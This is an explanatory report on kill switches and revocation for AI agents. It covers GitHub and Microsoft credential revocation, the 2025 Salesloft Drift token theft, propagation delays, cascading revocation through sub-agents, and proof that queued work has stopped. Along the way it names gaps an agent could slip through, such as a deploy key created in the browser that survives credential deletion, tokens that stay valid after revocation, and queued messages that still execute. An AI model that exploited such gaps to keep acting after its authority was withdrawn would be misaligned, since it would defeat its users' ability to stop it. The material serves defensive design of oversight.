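- **February.** GitHub's *Enterprise-wide credential management tools for incident response* (2026) let the owners of a company account cut off the credentials of all their users at once. GitHub advised them to do so only in a major incident, because it can break automated processes.
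- **June.** GitHub's *Self-service credential revocation for incident response* (2026) let owners do this for a single user. It also let members of company accounts revoke or delete all their own credentials in one action, without going through them key by key.
- **August.** GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* let administrators choose one kind of credential, such as personal access tokens, and leave the rest alone.

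The August change was made because the earlier controls also removed credentials that nobody had reason to distrust. In its guide for administrators, GitHub warns that a company that cuts off all its members may need months of work to recover. A single user has less to rebuild, but GitHub's *Revoking your credentials* warns that every script using the deleted tokens will stop working and that the user will have to create new keys.

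Even the widest of these actions leaves some credentials alone. GitHub lists what it includes:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Personal access tokens of both kinds | Tokens that an installed app uses to act as itself |
| Users' SSH keys, which prove identity when someone connects from the command line | Most deploy keys, which usually open a single project |
| Tokens that OAuth apps and GitHub's own type of app hold for a user | The temporary token that GitHub gives to its automated build jobs |

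Deleting a personal access token also deletes any deploy key that a program created with it, but a deploy key that somebody created on the website survives. An agent working in Ruth's browser could therefore create a key that outlasts the deletion of every credential in her name.

The two main actions also differ in reach. One withdraws a credential's access to the company's protected projects but leaves it working elsewhere on the site. The other deletes the credential and is available only for accounts that the company manages. Deletion runs in batches, so GitHub tells users to wait until the process finishes before creating replacements, because it might delete those too.

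Revoking credentials by type separates agents from people only if the user has planned ahead, since either can use any of these credentials. If Ruth used an SSH key for her own work and gave her agents only personal access tokens, deleting all the tokens would stop the agents at GitHub and leave her able to work.

GitHub's move away from all-or-nothing revocation is a good argument only against a global switch that also disconnects the user. Revoking by credential type helps only someone who knows which type caused the trouble, and Ruth doesn't know that on the evening she needs it. She needs to cut off all her agents and none of her own devices, and revoking by type does that only if she sorted her credentials beforehand.

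### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, a number of companies had to decide quickly how much access to withdraw from Drift, a program that acted for them. Drift was a chatbot for company websites, made by the sales-software firm Salesloft. Customers connected it to other services, including Salesforce, where many businesses keep records about their own customers. Drift held an OAuth token or an API key for each connection, which put it in much the same position as a gateway.

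According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the OAuth tokens for its customers' connections. The intruder could then use those tokens without accessing Drift again.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8–18 August | The thief uses Drift's tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts |
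| 9 August | The thief uses tokens for a second product, Drift Email, to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens for Salesforce |
| 28 August | Google announces that the thief also had the Drift Email tokens and says it has revoked them |
| 28 August | Salesforce disables the Drift connection, and later that day every other Salesloft connection |
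| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 7 September | Salesforce restores the Salesloft connections, except Drift |

The first revocation covered the connection where somebody had noticed the theft. According to Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Salesloft at first believed customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. Two days after publishing the report, Google added the finding about Drift Email and told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

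A wider cut on 20 August would have disabled the stolen mail tokens, which apparently kept working for about eight more days. It would have come too late to prevent the mail theft that Google found, which happened eleven days earlier. Google reports no misuse in those eight days, so the narrow cut may have done no further harm, but nobody could have counted on that at the time. It was a mistake to limit the cut to the service the thief had entered. The thief had broken into the program that held the tokens, so the cut should have covered every token that program held, for any service.

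The wider scope covered both OAuth tokens and API keys, which had to be revoked differently. Salesloft could invalidate the affected OAuth tokens for all customers by centrally replacing its own client keys. It couldn't revoke the API keys that customers had used to connect services, so it asked them to do so at each service. Ruth would likewise have to revoke the keys in her settings file at each service.

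On 28 August, Salesforce disabled Drift's connection, a step that its *Security Advisory* (2025) describes as a precaution. About fifteen hours later, it announced that it had disabled all Salesloft's other connections too. Salesloft's public log of the outage, *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), states that the company had found no sign of compromise in those. For ten days, Salesloft customers' sales activity did not reach their Salesforce records, and they had to reconcile the two sets of data before the link could resume. Salesforce could not have known on the 28th whether the other connections were clean. Given how the scope had grown that week, the precaution seems reasonable even though it probably cut off a good deal that was harmless.

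Customers could not end all of their exposure by disconnecting Drift. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, disconnected Drift and invalidated its tokens, then began to check which of its own suppliers used Drift. A supplier's connection to Drift might expose data about Workday, and only the supplier could end that connection.

Customers of the internet-services company Cloudflare had sometimes pasted passwords and keys into support requests, and the thief copied the text of those requests in a little over three minutes on 17 August (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare searched the text and found 104 working credentials for its own services. It saw no sign of misuse but replaced them all. Revoking Drift's tokens would have left those credentials valid, because they had never been issued to Drift.

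Ruth's mailbox may contain something similar, such as an old message containing a shared password. If her agent, or somebody using its token, has read that message, withdrawing the agent's authority doesn't change the password, so she has to change it herself.

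## How a revocation travels between services, and how long it takes

Ruth's agents would not all stop the moment she sent a revocation command, even if every service accepted the same command. The company that records a revocation is often not the one that has to enforce it, and many services check tokens without contacting anyone. A service's propagation delay is the time between a revocation request and when that service starts refusing the agent. The exposure window runs from when Ruth activates the switch until the last service refuses, so the slowest service determines its length.

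### Waiting for a token to expire

Some systems don't notify services of a revocation at all. If Ruth's mail server checks signed tokens on its own, revoking the grant cancels the agent's refresh token, but the agent can use its current access token until that expires. A one-hour token expires thirty minutes after the revocation on average. If her agents hold five one-hour tokens issued at unrelated times, they keep some access until the last one expires, which is fifty minutes after the revocation on average.

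Lifetimes could be much shorter. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests about five minutes, which is also the shortest Okta allows for AI agents' tokens. Each agent would then need twelve new tokens an hour for each service, and an authorization server that went down for more than five minutes would stop them all. Microsoft experimented with shorter lifetimes and found they made its services less reliable without removing the risk.

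*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) points out that the possible damage grows with the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. An agent that takes ten actions a second could take 3,000 before a five-minute token expired. The paper proposes limiting the number of actions instead, so that a token might allow 50 actions at any speed. South recommends such limits too, because revocation may arrive late. Something has to count the actions, though, and services that accept the same token need to share the count. A slow agent could also take days to use up 50 actions, so a sensible token would limit both the number of actions and the time.

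Token expiry protects users only if the server enforces it. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) found that A2A, a protocol agents use to give each other tasks, does not require tokens to expire, and that some stay valid for hours.

### Permissions that lapse without a signal

An agent with a refresh token normally keeps its access until someone revokes it. With a renewal signal, access ends unless the signal keeps arriving. For example, Ruth's phone might send a signed message to her gateway every minute, and each message would extend her agents' permissions for three minutes. If she activates the switch, the phone stops sending these messages. The gateway then starts refusing her agents no later than three minutes after the last message, even if no revocation command reaches it.

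*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials of this kind and leases (time-limited permissions) as ways to limit how long authority lasts after its controller is lost. They help most when somebody is interfering with Ruth's connection, because a thief could keep his access by blocking a revocation command but would lose it if he blocked the renewal signal.

But a flat phone battery also stops the agents, including one that was supposed to answer mail overnight. A three-minute lease with a signal every minute tolerates two lost messages. A longer lease tolerates more but delays revocation further. An always-on server could send the signal instead of the phone, but Ruth would then need a reliable way to tell the server to stop.

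### Asking the authorization server every time

With token introspection, which RFC 7662 defines for OAuth, a service asks whether a token is still good before acting on it:

1. The agent sends its request and token to the mail server.
2. The mail server forwards the token to the authorization server.
3. The authorization server replies that the token is active or inactive, and can add details such as its scope.
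4. The mail server carries out the request or refuses it.

When a service checks a token with the authorization server on every request, a revoked token fails at the next request. Services often cache the server's reply for a short time to avoid repeating the check, so a revoked token can keep working until the cached reply expires.

Introspection adds an extra trip across the network to each request. Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider for organizations, doesn't offer it. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)*, by the German security company ERNW, reports Microsoft's explanation that checking every call would be too expensive at its scale.

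Introspection also reduces privacy when a company other than Ruth's mail provider runs the authorization server, because that company receives a record of every time an agent uses the mail service. A mail provider that runs its own server already sees each request.

### Sending an event to each service

Services that receive broadcasts through the Shared Signals Framework don't have to check whether access has been revoked. Its companion, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines events such as "Session Revoked". When Ruth activates the switch, her identity provider sends a signed event to the calendar provider, which checks the signature and passes the revocation to all the servers that handle calendar requests. Any of those servers that then receives the agent's token refuses it, even though the token hasn't expired.

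A revocation can be delayed on its way to the calendar provider, if the event has to queue or the sender has to retry, and again inside the provider's service, if it has servers around the world. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* argues that analyses which treat revocation as instantaneous underestimate the harm, because much of the damage happens between the sender issuing a revocation and the recipient acknowledging it.

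This method creates almost no traffic while nothing is wrong, but when no events arrive, the service can't tell whether Ruth has revoked nothing or the connection has broken. The framework lets a service request a test event, so a service that did this every minute would discover a broken connection. It would still have to decide what to do with the agent's requests in the meantime.

### Publishing a list

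Under the IETF's Token Status List, the authorization server gives each token a numbered position in a list, then signs and publishes the list. In the simplest version, each position holds one bit, which shows whether the token is valid or revoked. A two-bit version can also mark a token as suspended, which would suit a user who wants to restore her agents' access the next day. The calendar provider downloads the list at intervals and checks the token's position whenever the agent sends a request.

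The delay is the age of the service's copy of the list, plus any time the authorization server takes to publish a new one. A list for a million tokens is about 125 kilobytes before compression, so a service could download it every few minutes. Downloading the list is more private than introspection, because the authorization server can't see which token the service is checking.

Services can check for revocations every few seconds if they have little data to fetch each time. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) tested a program that checks agents' requests before they run on cloud systems. Instead of a list, the program fetched a single number every five seconds, and raising that number invalidated older certificates. After a change, the program took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2 seconds, to refuse all requests. The average is what one would expect if changes fall at random between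 two fetches. A global switch could use one such number for each user, but a service with millions of users would then have to fetch a long list.

| Method | Longest delay | Load | Privacy cost | If the network fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The token's lifetime | One renewal per token in each lifetime | The authorization server sees when agents renew | The agent works until its token expires |
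| Renewal signal | The length of the lease | A steady stream of signals from each user | The recipient sees when the user's device is online | The agent stops when the lease runs out |
| Introspection | Almost none, or as long as the service reuses a reply | One query for every request | The authorization server sees every use | The service must refuse the request or accept it unchecked |
| Event | Travel time, with no limit if the event gets lost | One message to each service per revocation | The sender has a list of the user's services | The service goes on accepting the token |
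| Status list | The time between downloads | One download per service at each interval | Very little | The service relies on an old copy |

Services can combine these methods. If a service receives events and also checks expiry, its delay is the shorter of the event's travel time and the token's remaining life. The exposure window is the longest delay at any service. Suppose Ruth's mail provider refuses her agents after thirty seconds, but the event to her calendar provider gets lost while the agent's token there has forty minutes left. The exposure window is then forty minutes. If tokens lasted only five minutes, the window could be at most five minutes.

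### Microsoft's continuous access evaluation

Microsoft has used events of this kind in Entra ID since a public preview in 2020, under the name continuous access evaluation (CAE). Without it, an access token normally lasts 60 to 90 minutes. With CAE, Entra notifies participating services when one of these things happens:

- an administrator disables or deletes the user's account;
- somebody changes or resets the password;
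- an administrator turns on multifactor authentication for the user;
- an administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens;
- Microsoft's software rates the user as high-risk.

Microsoft aims for a response in near real time but warns that an event can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. It gave the same figure when it announced the initial rollout, but it doesn't promise that every revocation will be completed within that time.

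All five events concern the user as a whole, and none covers withdrawing a single program's permission. An administrator who wanted to stop an employee's agent this way would have to sign the employee out too.

Microsoft also extended token lifetimes to as much as 28 hours in sessions that support CAE, because it now relies on events to end access early. A stolen token that none of these events affects can therefore work for more than a day instead of an hour and a half. Microsoft says the longer lifetime makes applications more stable without weakening security, but that depends on every relevant event reaching every service, and ERNW found gaps in both the events and the services covered.

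To find out which services use CAE, ERNW requested tokens for every Microsoft service it could reach through five widely used client programs. Of the 740 readable tokens it received, each for a different service, only 33 (4.5%) were marked for CAE. Those 33 services include some of Microsoft's busiest, so CAE probably covers a larger share of activity than 4.5%.

| Takes part | No sign of support |
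|---|---|
| Exchange Online (mail and calendars) | Azure Resource Manager, which controls cloud systems |
| SharePoint Online (files) | Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys |
| Teams (chat and calls) | Azure Storage |
| Microsoft Graph, the common programming interface to Microsoft's services | Intune, which manages devices |

Azure DevOps, a service for software teams, added Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) after *Real-Time Security with Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) comes to Azure DevOps* (Wong, 2025) announced the change. Power Platform, a set of tools for building business apps, followed in August 2026, according to *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026). Only 7 of the 33 services ERNW examined issued the long-lived tokens.

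The program that requests the token must also support CAE. According to Microsoft, current versions of Outlook, Teams and OneDrive support it on the web, Windows, Mac, iOS and Android, and the Office apps support it on all of these except the web. Support also depends on which service the app is using, and Teams has only partial support when it opens mail or files.

Even when a service takes part, a client can ask for an ordinary access token, which no event can cancel before it expires. ERNW observed Microsoft's own apps doing this, and a thief with a stolen refresh token could do it deliberately.

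Organizations can reduce the risk of the 28-hour tokens by setting how often users must sign in. Whatever interval an administrator chooses, CAE tokens go back to lasting 60 to 90 minutes. ERNW recommends this, and it seems wise for anyone who might need to stop an agent quickly.

CAE also works largely within Microsoft. Microsoft has no public interface through which another company's service, such as Ruth's calendar provider, could receive the events. Organizations that route their traffic through a Microsoft security product do get some indirect protection.

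### Software identities and agents

A program can also sign in to Entra as itself. Entra represents it with a record called a service principal, and many business agents use one. On 26 August 2026 Microsoft published a post on instantly revoking service principals' tokens through CAE. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* describes how an administrator marks the service principal as compromised and Entra then revokes its access.

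According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the feature covers only requests that line-of-business applications send to Microsoft Graph. Disabling or deleting the service principal triggers revocation, as does a high risk rating from Microsoft's software. The feature excludes managed identities, whose credentials Azure manages, and developers have to opt in.

The August post publicized an ability that Microsoft had already documented. Vasil Michev tested it in May 2024 for *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals*, published on michev.info. He deleted the service principal of Graph Explorer, a Microsoft testing tool, and found that its token still worked for up to 24 hours after Entra had issued it. The tool held that token for a signed-in user, and Michev wondered whether Microsoft's protection covered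 only tokens that a program obtains for itself. If so, it would not cover the tokens held by Ruth's agents, which are also issued in a user's name.

Microsoft has not made clear whether the protection extends to agent identities, a newer type of record it created for AI agents. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) explains that agent identities are built on service principals, so the same events may work for them, but Microsoft's list of supported identities doesn't include them. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how to stop an agent from getting new tokens, but not what happens to tokens it already has. An administrator should therefore assume that a disabled agent can keep acting until its current token expires.

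Agents that act for a signed-in user may be easier to stop. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* explains that Entra issues their tokens to the user, so events about the user's account should also apply to the agent, provided that the agent's software requested a CAE token and the service supports CAE. An agent that uses an API key bypasses Entra, so these events won't stop it.

### How long deleted keys keep working

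Few measurements have been published, and their methods differ. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) tested Google's cloud keys for the security company Aikido. ERNW measured revocation in four Microsoft services with Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) by triggering eight kinds of event, three times each.

| Credential | Method | How long it kept working |
|---|---|---|
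| Google API key | Leon deleted ten keys over two days and sent 3 to 5 requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes | About 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of 16 |
| Google's newer Gemini API key | Leon deleted keys of this type as a comparison | About 1 minute |
| Google service account key | The same comparison | About 5 seconds |
| Token for SharePoint or Teams | ERNW sent a request every 10 seconds after each event until the service refused | Mostly 10 to 40 seconds |
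| Token for Exchange Online | The same | Often up to 5 minutes |
| Token for Microsoft Graph | The same | A few seconds to several minutes |

Leon also cites Eduard Agavriloae's earlier finding that deleted keys for Amazon's cloud, AWS, kept working for about four seconds, which was long enough for an intruder to create new ones.

Deleted Google API keys didn't stop working all at once. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one of Leon's trials and 5% in another, probably because different servers registered the deletion at different times. From a computer in Asia, the median success rate over the whole period was 22%. If each attempt had an independent 22% chance, an agent that tried ten times would have about a 92% chance of getting through at least once. Many programs retry automatically, so a single refusal is poor evidence that a service has cut an agent off. The propagation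 delay therefore has to be measured up to the point when the last server starts refusing requests.

Google first told Leon that it would not fix the delay, then reopened his report on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority fault, so the delay for API keys may now be shorter. Google was already revoking the other two keys much faster at the same scale. Leon advises people who delete a leaked API key to treat it as live for another 30 minutes.

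ERNW's figures are well within Microsoft's 15 minutes, but three measurements of each event are too few to show how long a rare delay might be. High risk ratings were the slowest to take effect, often taking two to five minutes even at the fast services, because Microsoft has to work out the rating before it can send the event. Changes of network location were the fastest. The services enforced them immediately in every test, because a participating service keeps its own copy of the location rules and can apply them without waiting to be notified. Ruth's payment service could similarly enforce a spending limit she had set beforehand, even if a revocation hadn't reached it yet.

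How an administrator withdraws access can affect the delay more than network speed does. A change to a user's group membership or to an access policy can take up to a day to reach Microsoft's services, so Microsoft advises revoking the user's sessions if the change is urgent. If an administrator disables an account and soon re-enables it, access also returns after a delay, typically 15 minutes for SharePoint and Teams and 35 to 40 minutes for Exchange.

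### When a service cannot check

When the network between a service and the authorization server fails, the service can't learn about new revocations. It can fail closed, by refusing every agent until the connection returns, or fail open, by accepting tokens that may have been revoked.

No design can avoid this choice. Suppose that the calendar server has lost contact with the authorization server and that an agent asks it to move a meeting. Consider two possible evenings:

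- On the first evening, Ruth has revoked nothing, and the server should move the meeting.
- On the second, she revoked the agent's authority a minute ago, and the server should refuse.

Because no message can get through, the calendar server has received the same information on both evenings and must respond the same way. Accepting is wrong on the second evening, while refusing, or waiting for the connection to return, interrupts legitimate work on the first. Faster hardware or a better token format would not change this.

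The argument is a version of the CAP theorem, a result about systems that keep the same information in several places. *A Brief Survey on Replica Consistency in Cloud Environments* (2020) illustrates it with two data centres that have lost contact. After somebody changes a record in one, a user of the other must either read the old version or wait. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) gives a similar short proof. If all messages get lost and a computer must still answer, it can only return the value it had before.

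Slow connections cause a milder form of the same problem. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021) treats a broken connection as a slow one with infinite delay. A service therefore has to decide how long it will act on old information. If it accepts tokens for up to ten minutes after its last successful check, every revocation takes effect within ten minutes, even during an outage. But an outage will also stop agents within ten minutes, or sooner if the last check was already a few minutes old when it began. A longer limit would let agents work through longer outages but could also delay revocations for longer, so the right limit depends on what the agent can do.

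The broker in *Sovereign Execution Broker* relied on its stored information for five seconds and then failed closed. It refused the request in all 1,000 test cases in which the researchers cut its connection. AWS, by contrast, can keep accepting long-term access keys indefinitely in a region that a network failure has separated from the central identity system. This keeps customers' systems running, but a key that somebody deletes elsewhere during the failure would presumably still work in that region.

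Whether a service should fail open, accepting agents when it can't check for revocations, depends on what the agents can do there. If a calendar fails open, an agent may move a few more meetings, which Ruth can move back. A payment service that fails open could let an agent spend her money, so it should refuse agents until it can check. Failing open is also dangerous if a thief can cause the outage, because he can then keep using a stolen token after it is revoked.

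While Ruth's laptop is offline, the agents on it can't reach her online accounts, such as her mail and bank, but they can still access the files on the laptop because no revocation can reach it. Protecting those files requires either a control on the laptop itself or a permission that expires unless the laptop receives a renewal signal.

### What web browsers did about revoked certificates

Browser developers faced this choice long before AI agents existed. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which a certificate authority signs and can revoke, for instance if someone steals the site's secret key. Browsers checked for revocation by downloading a list of revoked certificates from the authority or by querying the status of a single certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which works much like token introspection.

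Most browsers accepted a certificate if the revocation check got no answer. If they had refused, a fault at one certificate authority could have made all its customers' websites unreachable. Refusing could also have blocked the sign-in pages on hotel Wi-Fi, which have to load before the browser can reach anything else. But somebody who impersonates a website often controls the victim's connection and can block the check. In 2012, Google engineer Adam Langley compared such checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Google's Chrome browser then dropped most live checks and began to receive a short list of important revocations with its updates.

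OCSP also gave certificate authorities a record of the sites people visited. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues certificates to a large part of the web, cited privacy as a reason for closing its OCSP service in August 2025.

Browser makers and certificate authorities have since relied more on expiry. The maximum certificate lifetime, once several years, fell to 398 days in 2020 and to 200 days in March 2026, and will fall to 47 days in March 2029. Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last about six days and contain no address for checking revocation, because they expire so soon.

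Short-lived certificates became practical for websites only when site owners could renew them automatically. Agents already renew their OAuth tokens automatically, so token lifetimes of minutes are realistic. Failing closed should also be easier for the services that agents use. A calendar provider usually deals with a few authorization servers over reliable connections, whereas a browser may have to check certificates from many authorities over an unreliable hotel network. A refusal also stops only the agent, so Ruth can still open her calendar herself.

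## Sub-agents, queued work and proof that revocation is complete

After a service starts refusing requests from Ruth's agent, it may still accept requests from that agent's sub-agents or finish a job it queued before the revocation. A kill switch that ignores either case can report that everything has stopped while something is still running.

### How authority passes from agent to agent

Suppose Ruth lets agent A plan a trip. A gives agent B, which books hotels, authority to charge up to $400 to her card. B passes some of that authority to agent C, which belongs to another company and pays the hotel. Ruth approved only A. If she revokes A's authority, the revocation should cascade to B and then to C.

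If sub-agents B and C use copies of agent A's token, revoking that token stops all three. But if B obtained its own token, a payment service may treat it as a separate permission and keep accepting it. Revocation can cascade from A to B and C only if somebody recorded that their authority came from A.

Databases have long had the same problem, because a user with access to some data can often let in other users, who can let in more. Hagström, Jajodia, Parisi-Presicce and Wijesekera (2001) sorted the ways of revoking such access in *Revocations: A Classification*. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, explain the classification, which rests on three choices:

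| Choice | Milder option | Stricter option |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation: what happens further down the chain | Local: A loses its authority, while B and C keep theirs | Global: B and C lose theirs too |
| Dominance: what happens if C also has a grant from another agent | Weak: C keeps the other grant | Strong: C loses that grant too, if the agent that made it depends on the person revoking |
| Resilience: whether the revocation lasts | Delete: the permission goes, but another agent can grant it again | Negative: a ban overrides old and new permissions until somebody lifts it |

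Three choices with two options each give eight kinds of revocation, and the right one depends on the reason for revoking. For example, the permissions an employee gave to colleagues should usually stay in place when he moves to another post, but they should be revoked if he abused his access.

Ruth doesn't know which agent misbehaved, so she needs a global revocation. She also needs a ban, because otherwise an agent that the cascade hasn't reached yet could restore the authority of one that has just lost it. A ban leaves the original permissions on record, so she can restore them later by lifting it. Mistaken deletions are harder to reverse. Cramer and Casini describe a user who deletes somebody else's access and then turns out to be untrustworthy. Taking away his power to revoke doesn't bring back the access he deleted.

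They also found that the result under the 2001 rules can depend on a race. Suppose Ruth has authorized B and C separately, and B is about to authorize C as well when Ruth makes a strong, global deletion of B's access. C keeps the access Ruth gave it if her deletion comes first, but loses it if B authorizes C first. A global switch avoids this race because it withdraws C's access anyway, but the race could matter when Ruth wants to cut off a single agent.

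### An agent that works for two people

Ruth works on her software project with a colleague, Omar. Each has a coding agent, and both agents send their changes to the same testing agent. The testing agent passes finished changes to a publishing agent at another company. Ruth now activates her switch.

If the switch revokes everything downstream of Ruth's coding agent, the testing and publishing agents stop, and so does Omar's work. If it leaves the testing agent running because Omar still needs it, that agent might keep publishing changes under Ruth's authority.

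Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, work out which agents should lose their authority in such a case. They draw the delegations as a graph, with an arrow from each giver of authority to each receiver. Authority starts at certain trusted points called roots, which here are Ruth and Omar. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken chain of arrows leads to it from a root. When somebody withdraws a delegation *e* from a graph *G*, the agents that lose their authority are:

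T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that a chain connects to a root, and the backslash means "without". The formula gives the agents that had such a chain before the withdrawal but not after it. A computer can find them by searching the graph twice, which took about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents.

In the example, withdrawing the delegation from Ruth's coding agent to the testing agent leaves Omar's chain intact, so neither shared agent loses its authority over the project. If Omar weren't involved, both would lose it, including the one at the other company. The calculation applies to one permission at a time. If the testing agent could also read Ruth's mailbox, it would lose that access, because no chain from Omar grants it.

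A global switch should remove all of a user's delegations from the graph and then calculate once which agents to stop. A program that calculates each withdrawal separately from the original graph and combines the results can miss some agents. Suppose two of Ruth's agents both support the same sub-agent. Withdrawing either delegation alone leaves the sub-agent with the other one, so neither calculation stops it, and it keeps running after both delegations have gone. Liu and colleagues tried this method on 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals in random graphs, and it missed at least one agent in about 21% of them.

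To test the rule on agent software, they ran 25 small workflows in LangGraph, 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent received authority from more than one other agent. They then compared different rules on 1,960 withdrawals of a single delegation:

| Rule | Exactly right | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| VERA's formula | 100% | None |
| Revoke everything downstream | 35.7% | Cut off the shared agent in all 320 cases where it had another supporter |
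| Revoke downstream, but only within one company | 49.0% | Missed agents in all 880 cases where the revocation should have reached another company |

VERA's perfect score was guaranteed because its formula also defines the right answer. The other rules' failure rates are more informative, but they depend on which workflows the researchers chose, and repeating each workflow 20 times added no variety. Liu and colleagues also extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 published LangGraph applications, and 31 of the graphs contained a step that received work from more than one other step. Sharing may therefore be common, although the graphs show the flow of work rather than authority.

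VERA also lets a service check a claimed cascade for itself. The company behind the delegating agent signs each delegation, and the company behind the receiving agent signs a list of every delegation that agent has accepted. Nobody can then make the testing agent look unsupported by hiding Omar's delegation. In the LangGraph tests, the checker rejected all 260 attempts to omit a supporter and all 500 revocations signed by someone without the right to revoke.

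The formula assumes that one supporter is enough. If a payment needs approval from both Ruth and Omar, it gives the wrong answer when only one of them withdraws, because the agent should then lose its authority. VERA also doesn't cover how revocations reach the service, so its answer is only as current as the delegations and revocations that have arrived. Nor does it cover work that an agent has already passed on.

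### A message left in the queue

Zhu and Wang study that leftover work in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. Their opening example involves a remote worker, a program that carries out jobs for two people. Suppose that these are Ruth and Omar, and that Ruth's agent has reserved a hotel room and put a message in a queue telling the worker to complete the booking. Ruth then shuts the agent down. Everything she can check looks fine:

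- The task system has acknowledged the cancellation.
- The authorization server has revoked the agent's token.
- The agent's process has ended.

But the message entered the queue before any of this happened. The worker picks it up and turns the reservation into a booking, and the hotel doesn't ask for the token again.

Stopping the worker would break Omar's jobs. Leaving it alone could let Ruth's revoked authority live on in a worker that now runs for Omar. Zhu and Wang therefore look for proof of something narrower than a complete standstill. They want to show that nothing more can take effect on Ruth's authority, even if the worker stays busy for Omar. They call this "root-scoped quiescence", with Ruth's original grant as the root. The proof takes four steps:

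1. **Make the cut.** Ruth's grant has a version number, say 7. When she activates the switch, a permanent record retires version 7, and no agent can obtain or pass on authority under it any more. The same entry fixes the list of services that must report back and the list of messages already in transit.
2. **Install the fences.** Each service on the list learns of the cut and puts up a fence. From then on it refuses any action that relies on version 7.
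3. **Find the carriers.** A carrier is anything that can keep, pass on or use the old authority, such as a token, a sub-agent's task, a queued message, a timer, an automatic retry or a hotel reservation. Each service has to find the carriers it holds and show that none can cause another action under version 7.
4. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message between services has its own tracking number, and the proof must show how each message ended.

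The cut and the fences can't all happen at once, so the hotel might accept the booking after Ruth activates the switch but before the hotel's fence is up. The proof can still be finished if the hotel issues a receipt showing that it accepted the booking before the fence and that no further action can follow from it. A finished proof can therefore include actions Ruth would have liked to prevent.

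Messages must be accounted for separately because two services can each correctly report that they have no work left while a message is travelling between them. Each message must have exactly one outcome: the receiving service accepts it, a fence refuses it, or it expires under a deadline that the service enforces. When the service accepts a message, the resulting job becomes a carrier there. Comparing the number of messages sent and received is not enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

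The shared worker may continue a job from Ruth only if Omar's authority is enough for exactly the same job. The system has to make a new decision and replace her authority with his in a single step, which Zhu and Wang call a "rebind". A job that needs both people's authority has to stop.

A program must not authorize a change by combining parts of different approvals. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service ticket with two approvals. One is still live but applies to an old version of the ticket, and the other applies to the current version but has been revoked. A program that checks separately for a live approval and a matching version finds both and makes the change, although no live approval covers it.

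Once the services have reported, the checker returns one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every listed service has a fence, no carrier can cause another action under the old authority, and every message is accounted for |
| Not quiescent | The evidence shows a specific problem, such as a live task or an action accepted after a fence |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing or contradictory, but nobody has found a specific problem |

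If there is both a known problem and missing evidence, the verdict is based on the known problem. Neither that verdict nor the one for missing evidence becomes "quiescent" just because time passes. If one service can neither list its outstanding work nor install a fence, the verdict can't be "quiescent", because an outside observer can't tell whether that service has nothing left to do or is about to act. "Quiescent" also applies only to the listed services, so a service left off the list could still be accepting the old authority.

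### Testing the fence without real services

Zhu and Wang tested their design on 17 cases whose expected outcomes they had registered beforehand, and the software produced the expected outcome in every case. In the main comparison, a worker program scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway.

| Controls in place | Executions | Result of the late action |
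|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted both times |
| Cancellation and cut | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, cut and fence | 2 | Refused both times |
| The same controls, after the system restarted | 1 | Refused |
| The same controls, with a program that had started before the cut | 1 | Refused |

In each of the first three rows, the worker had scheduled the action before the cut or fence, so the difference in outcome came from the fence. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. Zhu and Wang then altered the recorded histories in 44 ways and recomputed the digital fingerprints so that they would not expose the tampering. The checker rejected all 44 altered histories, so it was checking the recorded events as well as the fingerprints.

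No mail provider, bank or hotel took part, and the simulated actions were entries in a local file. The tests show that the software follows its own rules in the cases its designers thought of, but not whether a real provider could find every carrier, put its fence in the right place or report accurately, or how long that would take. The accompanying mathematical proof doesn't settle these questions either, because it assumes that providers do these things correctly.

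### The same gap in real software

Experiments on working message systems suggest that carriers are easy to miss. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studied Kafka, which passes messages between programs through a group of servers. He first assumed that a revocation was complete once every server had applied it. He then paused a request just after it passed its permission check, and resumed it once all the servers had applied the revocation. Kafka still stored the request's message.

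His remedy was a fence that blocks new requests and doesn't report completion until earlier ones have finished. It closed the gap in a test system without delaying unrelated requests, but it covers only one kind of write on a fixed group of servers. An empty queue is also poor evidence that all work has stopped. He found that NATS, another message system, can report no stored or waiting messages while work it has already handed out can still publish results.

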